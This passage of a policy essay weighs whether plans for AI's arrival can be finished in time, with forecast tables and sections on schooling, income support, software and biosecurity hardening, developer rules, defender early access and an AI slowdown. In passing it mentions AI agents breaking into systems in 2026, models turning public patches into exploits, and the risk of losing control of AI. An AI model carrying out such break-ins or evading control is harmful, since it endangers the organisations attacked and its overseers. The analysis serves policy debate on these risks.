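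The comparison with oil states is weaker than it looks. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) found no general tendency, over two centuries, for oil and minerals to make countries less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that oil has been bad for democracy since about 1980, after many governments took control of the revenue from foreign companies. If they are right, AI's effect on democracy depends heavily on who collects the profits and how strong a country's institutions already are. Pensioners are another reason for doubt, since they have great influence in many democracies though they no longer work. However, they are a minority, and younger workers expect to become pensioners themselves.

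*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. The assumption needs defending, because mass unemployment could cut consumer spending or lead to unrest, and either might stop investment in AI long before people lost control.

The argument has little support as a description of the present, because most executives still report that AI has had no effect on employment. But the harm it warns of might be impossible to undo, so it deserves to be taken seriously. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Governments could start collecting these figures while voters still have the power to act on them.

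### When each side would be right

In software, AI will probably favour defence in the long run. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects developers to build AI checks into their work and produce code that is harder to attack than ever. The danger is greatest before then, while old flaws are easy to find and still unpatched.

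Defenders therefore need strong models far enough ahead of attackers to fix flaws and install the patches. Maintainers take two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and organisations take a median of 107 days to install a patch for a flaw that nobody is known to be exploiting. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind at hacking, so if the whole process takes about four months, defenders could close roughly half of such flaws before those models caught up. This rough estimate allows no time for flaws to await review, as thousands now do. If the lag shrinks by another month or two and organisations install patches no faster, most flaws will still be open when criminals can find them cheaply.

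Defenders also do better when one organisation can protect everybody. Firefox updates itself on most computers, so Mozilla's 271 repairs reached users who did not know about them. AI could help much less with measures that every hospital has to test, pay for and practise, or that a parliament has to debate. For such measures, AI progress will probably outrun adaptation unless people shorten these steps or slow AI down. Shortening the steps is safe only if somebody can still notice a mistake and reverse it.

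## Which plans can be finished before the forecast dates?

A plan is in time if people can finish it before the AI it prepares for arrives. US airlines fitted stronger cockpit doors within 19 months of the September 11 attacks. A defence adopted that quickly, starting today, would be in place by July 2028. That would be early enough if AGI arrives in 2050 but too late if AI can replace human researchers in 2027.

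### Durations against forecasts

Based on forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, AGI has roughly a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, so a change completed that year has about an 80% chance of coming before AGI. That chance falls to about 60% for a change completed in 2050 and 40% for one completed in 2065.

Lifland and colleagues' forecasts leave much less time. The group gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, so a change finished at the end of 2027 has a 35–65% chance of coming before that AI. The change would probably come after a Superhuman AI Researcher. All these figures are rough, because the panel's figures combine medians from separate questions and the two groups forecast different events.

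The table estimates when work that starts in December 2026 would finish if it moved at the pace of past changes. Where that pace is a 10–90 time, the estimate assumes that a tenth of the people or organisations have already changed.

| Past change | Time taken | Finish date at that pace | Chance of beating AGI (expert panel) | Chance of beating top-expert AI (AI Futures Project) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
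| British drivers wearing belts, once the law applied | Under 2 months | February 2027 | Over 80% | Higher than 35–65% |
| California's AI disclosure law, from bill to force | About 1 year | December 2027 | Over 80% | 35–65% |
| Stronger cockpit doors | 19 months | July 2028 | Over 80% | Lower |
| Year 2000 repairs | 2.2 years | Early 2029 | Over 80% | Lower |
| US workplace safety rule with a deadline | 55 months | Mid-2031 | Over 80% | Lower |
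| US workplace safety rule, average | 93 months | Late 2034 | Over 80% | Lower |
| American babies kept off their stomachs | 8.8 years | Autumn 2035 | Over 80% | Lower |
| First pupils to complete England's computing curriculum | 13 years | 2040 | Just under 80% | Lower |
| Americans wearing seat belts | 36 years | 2062 | 40–60% | Lower |
| American support for same-sex marriage | 51 years | 2077 | 20–40% | Lower |

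If the panel's forecast is right, lawmakers have time to pass almost any rule, and campaigners have time to change some habits. Only changes that a single decision can bring about would have a reasonable chance of being finished by the earlier date that Lifland and colleagues forecast.

The choice of forecast matters less for plans against misuse, because criminals don't need AGI to do harm. They can already clone voices and download models that attack software. The deadline for defending against those dangers is a few months away or has passed.

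### What half a plan is worth

Since nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, planners also need to ask what a plan would have achieved if AI interrupted it. Suppose two plans each take ten years and advance steadily, and AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years. One is a treaty that has no effect until every country has ratified it, and it has a 50% chance of being in force when AI arrives. The other protects hospitals one at a time. It has a 50% chance of being finished when AI arrives, and if unfinished it will be halfway done on average, so it will have protected an average of 75% of hospitals. If AI is instead equally likely to arrive at any time in the next five years, the treaty will not take effect in time, but the hospital programme will still have protected an average of 25% of hospitals.

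Some measures look like the hospital programme but work more like the treaty. For example, if only half the companies that sell made-to-order DNA check what customers order, a terrorist can buy from the other half.

A plan also stays useful if it helps against other dangers. A stockpile of masks works against flu whether or not anyone uses AI to design a virus. Narayanan and Kapoor call such measures "no regret" policies in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Their examples include early warning systems, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government.

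Seven plans come up most often, and they differ greatly in how many people have to act. The numbers here are for the United States.

| Plan | Who has to change | Closest past case | Worth if half finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading the public | About 240 million eligible voters | Same-sex marriage; attention to civil rights in 1963 | Little, until politicians act |
| AI literacy and schooling | About 13,000 school districts | England's computing curriculum | Some, for each pupil taught |
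| Retraining and income support | Millions of workers for retraining, one legislature for payments | Pandemic payments; South Korea's health insurance | High for payments, low for retraining |
| Hardening software and biological defences | Software makers and nearly every organisation; DNA suppliers and health agencies | Year 2000 repairs; COVID-19 vaccines | High for most measures, low for DNA screening |
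| Rules for large developers | One legislature and about six companies | The phase-out of CFCs | Moderate |
| Early access for defenders | One developer and a few hundred organisations | A secret internet repair in 2008 | High for software makers |
| Slowing AI | A few companies and at least two governments | The Montreal Protocol; nuclear non-proliferation | High, if others use the time |

### Persuading the public

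Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to warn general readers about AI, and groups such as PauseAI campaign to do the same. Much of the work of persuading the public is already done. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. Large majorities of Americans also want AI regulated.

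These campaigns still lack enough attention from voters, and nobody can schedule that. If they had to win support at the pace of same-sex marriage, they would finish in the 2070s, but attention can rise faster. The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's main problem rose tenfold during 1963. Public agreement alone achieves little. Background checks on gun buyers failed in the Senate after Sandy Hook despite overwhelming public support. Campaigners could persuade a few undecided senators within a single Congress, which is a much smaller job than persuading 240 million voters.

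### AI literacy and schooling

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund AI literacy because private firms will invest too little in it. Many of the 386 experts in a 2026 survey also favour it, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure*. Of those who answered, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life within ten years, and 45% thought people would be only a little resilient to that change or not at all. Most wanted institutions to change first, since individuals can hardly protect themselves from automated decisions they cannot see. The weak results of phishing training support this view.

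In September 2026, two of the largest school systems, New York City and Los Angeles, announced bans on student use of generative AI, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. A district can ban AI quickly because it doesn't have to train teachers first, but the ban doesn't stop students from using AI at home.

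Schools have little evidence on how AI affects learning. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. A moratorium on classroom use that a school board can lift next year is therefore defensible. Schools could still teach pupils how AI works and how fraudsters use it.

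On England's timetable, a new curriculum would reach classrooms in 2029. Each lesson helps the pupils who get it, so the programme would have some value even if it were only half finished. But a school curriculum won't reach today's adults, who will run the companies and cast nearly all the votes for the next decade.

### Retraining and income support

This plan has more time than most, because jobs disappear only after employers start replacing people. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that American unemployment is below 5% and that employment and wages have risen even in some jobs that seemed easy to automate. They still favour stronger safety nets and suggest taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts.

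Governments can send money quickly if they already know where to send it. Congress passed its main pandemic relief law on 27 March 2020, and more than 80 million Americans had received a payment by the end of April. Help for self-employed people took longer because states had to build a new unemployment scheme for them. Congress's auditors later estimated that fraudsters took at least $100 billion from pandemic unemployment programmes. If a government registered freelancers and tested its payment systems now, it could pay those freelancers far sooner in a crisis, even if it never designed a permanent scheme.

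Retraining is slower and its results vary. Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022) found that training programmes for jobs in a particular industry can raise earnings by more than a tenth, but these programmes screen applicants, so they may not work as well for everyone. The main federal programme for workers who lose jobs to foreign competition stopped taking new applicants in July 2022 because Congress did not renew it.

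If AI can beat top experts at virtually all tasks in 2028, a two-year accounting course that starts today will be nearly useless, and the plan's income support will matter more.

### Hardening software and biological defences

Narayanan and Kapoor, Bernardi and colleagues, and many security researchers want stronger defences outside the AI. These defences have progressed most in software. Companies in Anthropic's Project Glasswing verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic expects the true number to be at least five times higher, because only some of its partners answered its survey. Outsiders cannot check either figure, and finding a flaw improves security only once someone repairs it.

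By VulnCheck's count, Anthropic's public list of open-source flaws grew by 4,613 findings between early September and early November, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15. The list misses many repairs, so more flaws have been fixed than it shows. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked findings to maintainers who asked to see everything. These maintainers get the information sooner but have to check it themselves.

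Publishing a security fix can endanger users who don't have it yet. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October test in which researchers gave GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Firefox updates itself, so users of most other software probably stay exposed for longer. Using AI to write the fixes may not solve the problem either, since The Hacker News cites a finding by the security company Veracode that about 44% of AI coding tasks introduced a security weakness.

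Organisations can improve their security without waiting for every fix. Anthropic recommends asking users for a second proof of identity when they log in, choosing stricter default settings and keeping detailed activity records. These measures help whichever flaw an attacker uses, and a hospital that adopts them is safer the same day, even if no other hospital does. At the pace of the Year 2000 repairs, readiness would pass 90% in early 2029. That estimate is optimistic because the Year 2000 problem had a fixed date, and no criminals were trying to get round the repairs.

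AI might help someone design a biological weapon, but as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, that person would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. DNA suppliers can therefore block some attacks by screening orders. In 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft reported that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software missed many of them. They had privately warned the software's makers, whose updated tools caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. So a few companies can fix a weakness in screening quickly once they know about it. Requiring every supplier to screen orders takes government action, which has been slower. An executive order in May 2025 gave American officials 90 days to revise the government's screening rules, but they missed the deadline.

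Vaccines, masks and disease monitoring need larger budgets than screening, but they lose less of their value when only partly complete. Half a stockpile of masks protects about half as many nurses, and a factory that can switch between vaccines is useful in any pandemic. Testing and producing a vaccine take far longer than designing one, so governments would gain most by preparing trials and factories in advance.

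### Rules for a few large developers

Regulators can act quickly when they have only a few organisations to deal with. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, partly because of automated trading. Five weeks later, regulators approved automatic trading pauses for individual shares. Narayanan and Kapoor cite such pauses as an example of good regulation of risky automation.

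Kapoor and Narayanan note that people who disagree about almost everything else support some of the same rules for AI developers, including transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Audits need skilled auditors and agreed tests, which take longer to create than a duty to publish a safety plan. California's law took about a year, and a federal version that took as long would apply by the end of 2027.

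Half-finished rules are moderately useful, because companies can start reporting incidents before anyone is ready to audit them. But a duty protects no one until it comes into force, and European firms will not face the AI Act's main high-risk duties until December 2027. Rules for six companies also can't stop criminals from misusing models that are already on their own computers.

### Early access for defenders

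In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner proposes using the adaptation buffer, the time between when a capability first appears at the leading companies and when it becomes widely available, to prepare for misuse. Defenders know during this time what criminals will soon be able to do. They can use the newest models to find weaknesses, train the staff of power and water companies, and plan how to recover from an attack.

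The plan relies on the difference between training the world's most capable model, which keeps getting more expensive, and reaching a fixed level of ability, which keeps getting cheaper. Governments can keep track of the few companies that can afford to train the most capable model. But Toner estimates that an ability that needs a world-class computing cluster often needs only a good laptop a couple of years later. Governments therefore can't permanently keep a given hacking ability from criminals, but they can delay its spread while others prepare.

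Anthropic tried this in 2026, giving Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. At one bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email and made fake phone calls. In October, Anthropic opened three levels of access to security teams that pass its checks. In a test of 50 hacking tasks, its safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 at the lowest level and none at the next, according to The Hacker News. A criminal who stole an account at the lowest level would therefore gain little.

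Two hundred organisations is still a small number when the United States alone has about 6,000 hospitals. Most of those hospitals depend on their suppliers for fixes, which the hospitals then have to install.

The closest precedent suggests that people who install software fixes get much less time than those who make them. In early 2008, the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Software makers met in secret in March and released their fixes together on 8 July, more than three months later. The details of the flaw leaked 13 days after the release, and working attacks appeared within days, so everyone else had about two weeks to install the fixes.

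The length of today's buffer depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026) measured the lag in general ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a public Claude model had reached 64 days before Kimi's release in November. Nobody had released a better open model by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. In May, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculated 4.4 months from METR's time horizons.

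The lag in hacking seems somewhat longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates it at four to seven months, based mainly on 70 short tasks and a simulated attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reported a similar figure for a newer model. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The longer estimate may be more realistic for unfamiliar work, because developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen.

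It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. Mozilla found that open models doubled their time horizons every 3.9 months and closed models every 5.5 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But METR's latest doubling time for the best models is 3.6 months, so the leaders seem to have sped up too. Raschka points out that companies may also have stronger private models, but these lengthen the buffer only if the companies let defenders use them.

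If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one as good at hacking as Mythos Preview was due between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that Mythos Preview was an unusually big jump, which others may take longer to match. Even a ten-month lag would extend the time for fixing flaws only to February 2027. At the start of November 2026, thousands of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known fix.

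A change that has barely started makes little progress in six months. At the pace of the Year 2000 repairs, the share of organisations that are ready would rise from 10% to 23% in that time, or from 50% to 73% if half were ready at the start. With an extra year's warning, it would rise from 10% to 69%. This supports Toner's suggestion that companies and governments should work harder at predicting dangerous capabilities, since a good forecast lets defenders start preparing before the model exists.

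Toner accepts that the plan could fail if several threats arrive within a few years, writing, "I don't particularly like our chances." Toner also doubts that the plan would do much about AI systems escaping human control.

### Slowing AI development

Lifland and colleagues think the whole industry should pause or deliberately slow down, and that an international agreement should follow. Their main reason is that companies are not on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher reliably pursue the goals they intend. They think it would be extremely dangerous to let an AI without that reliability help build its successors. As a side benefit, a slowdown would give hospitals and legislatures more time to adapt.

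If AI that beats top experts would otherwise arrive at the end of 2027, a defence that spreads as fast as cockpit doors did would need a delay of seven months, and one that spreads as fast as the Year 2000 repairs did would need 14 months. A workplace-style rule with a deadline would need a delay of three and a half years, and a change in habits as fast as the one in babies' sleeping position would need nearly eight years. A slowdown of a year or two would therefore give well-prepared emergency measures enough time, but would do little for the other plans.

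Only a few organisations would have to agree to a slowdown, but they include rivals. A pause by American companies alone might do harm, because Chinese developers of open-weight models could catch up within months. The next dangerous capability might then appear first in a model that anyone can download, leaving defenders no buffer. An effective slowdown would need at least the American and Chinese governments to take part, and each would need a way to check what the other is training. Toner thinks features built into AI chips might eventually make such checks possible, but the technology needs much more work.

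There has been little progress. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 to improve its own security, and the draft SAFE AI Act would let officials limit how fast companies increase their models' abilities. Mozilla reports that policymakers in Washington debated a ban on open-weight models over the summer and decided against it.

A treaty seems to have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and nine have them today. American promises to defend allies also helped, and enriched uranium is much harder to copy than a computer file. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* objects that the treaty did not stop the spread of nuclear weapons and that a treaty will not rein in AI either. But a slowdown only has to delay AI, which is easier than stopping it.

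### Resilience or a slowdown

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments should invest in resilience instead of restricting who can have powerful AI. Rivals can match a new model within months, because the methods are widely known and the cost keeps falling. To hold a capability back for longer, a government would have to license new models, restrict open-weight ones and perhaps control where researchers may work. Governments would probably keep these powers after the danger passed and use them again for the next technology. Restrictions also depend on a single barrier, so one leak or one cheaper training method could leave an unprepared society exposed.

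Kapoor and Narayanan draw on the history of computer security. Programs that find software flaws automatically have been better than people at parts of the job for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these programs than attackers did, because they knew their own systems better. The American government tried to restrict encryption software in the 1990s and later gave up most of those limits. Encryption then made online shopping and banking safe. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet's early years were rough, and that 15-year-olds shut down leading websites.

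If restrictions can delay criminals by only a few months, as they argue, most defences won't be ready in time. They acknowledge that resilience needs far more people to act than a restriction does, and they doubt that the American government is good at organising such work. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, but they also say that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt it. Slow adoption therefore gives workers time to adapt but doesn't delay attacks on hospitals.

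Much of their case is also against trying to keep an existing ability from every criminal forever, rather than against a slowdown. That would need intrusive controls, which would still fail. Slowing the most advanced training involves a few companies with enormous data centres, which are much easier to watch. Toner, who opposes long-term restrictions to prevent misuse, thinks some controls on the most advanced training are realistic.

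The deepest disagreement is about losing control of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent and treat deception by AI as an engineering problem. If they are right, a slowdown mainly deprives people of better medicine and cheaper services. But patching hospitals' software would not make up for losing control of AI, which could happen if they are wrong. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 make that danger harder to dismiss, although careless security was partly to blame.

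The two sides can support most of the same policies, including audits, incident reports, better software and pandemic defences. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time. The two sides disagree about open-weight models, which Narayanan and Kapoor want to promote so that more defenders have good tools and no company becomes too powerful. They concede that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and say governments should be ready to change course. But a government that changed course couldn't recall models that thousands of people had already downloaded.

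A slowdown has weaknesses even if governments agree to one. If companies kept building data centres during a pause, the first training run afterwards could be much larger than any before it, and AI might improve in a sudden jump instead of gradually. People may also waste the extra time, as most organisations did for two decades after the first warning about the Year 2000 problem.
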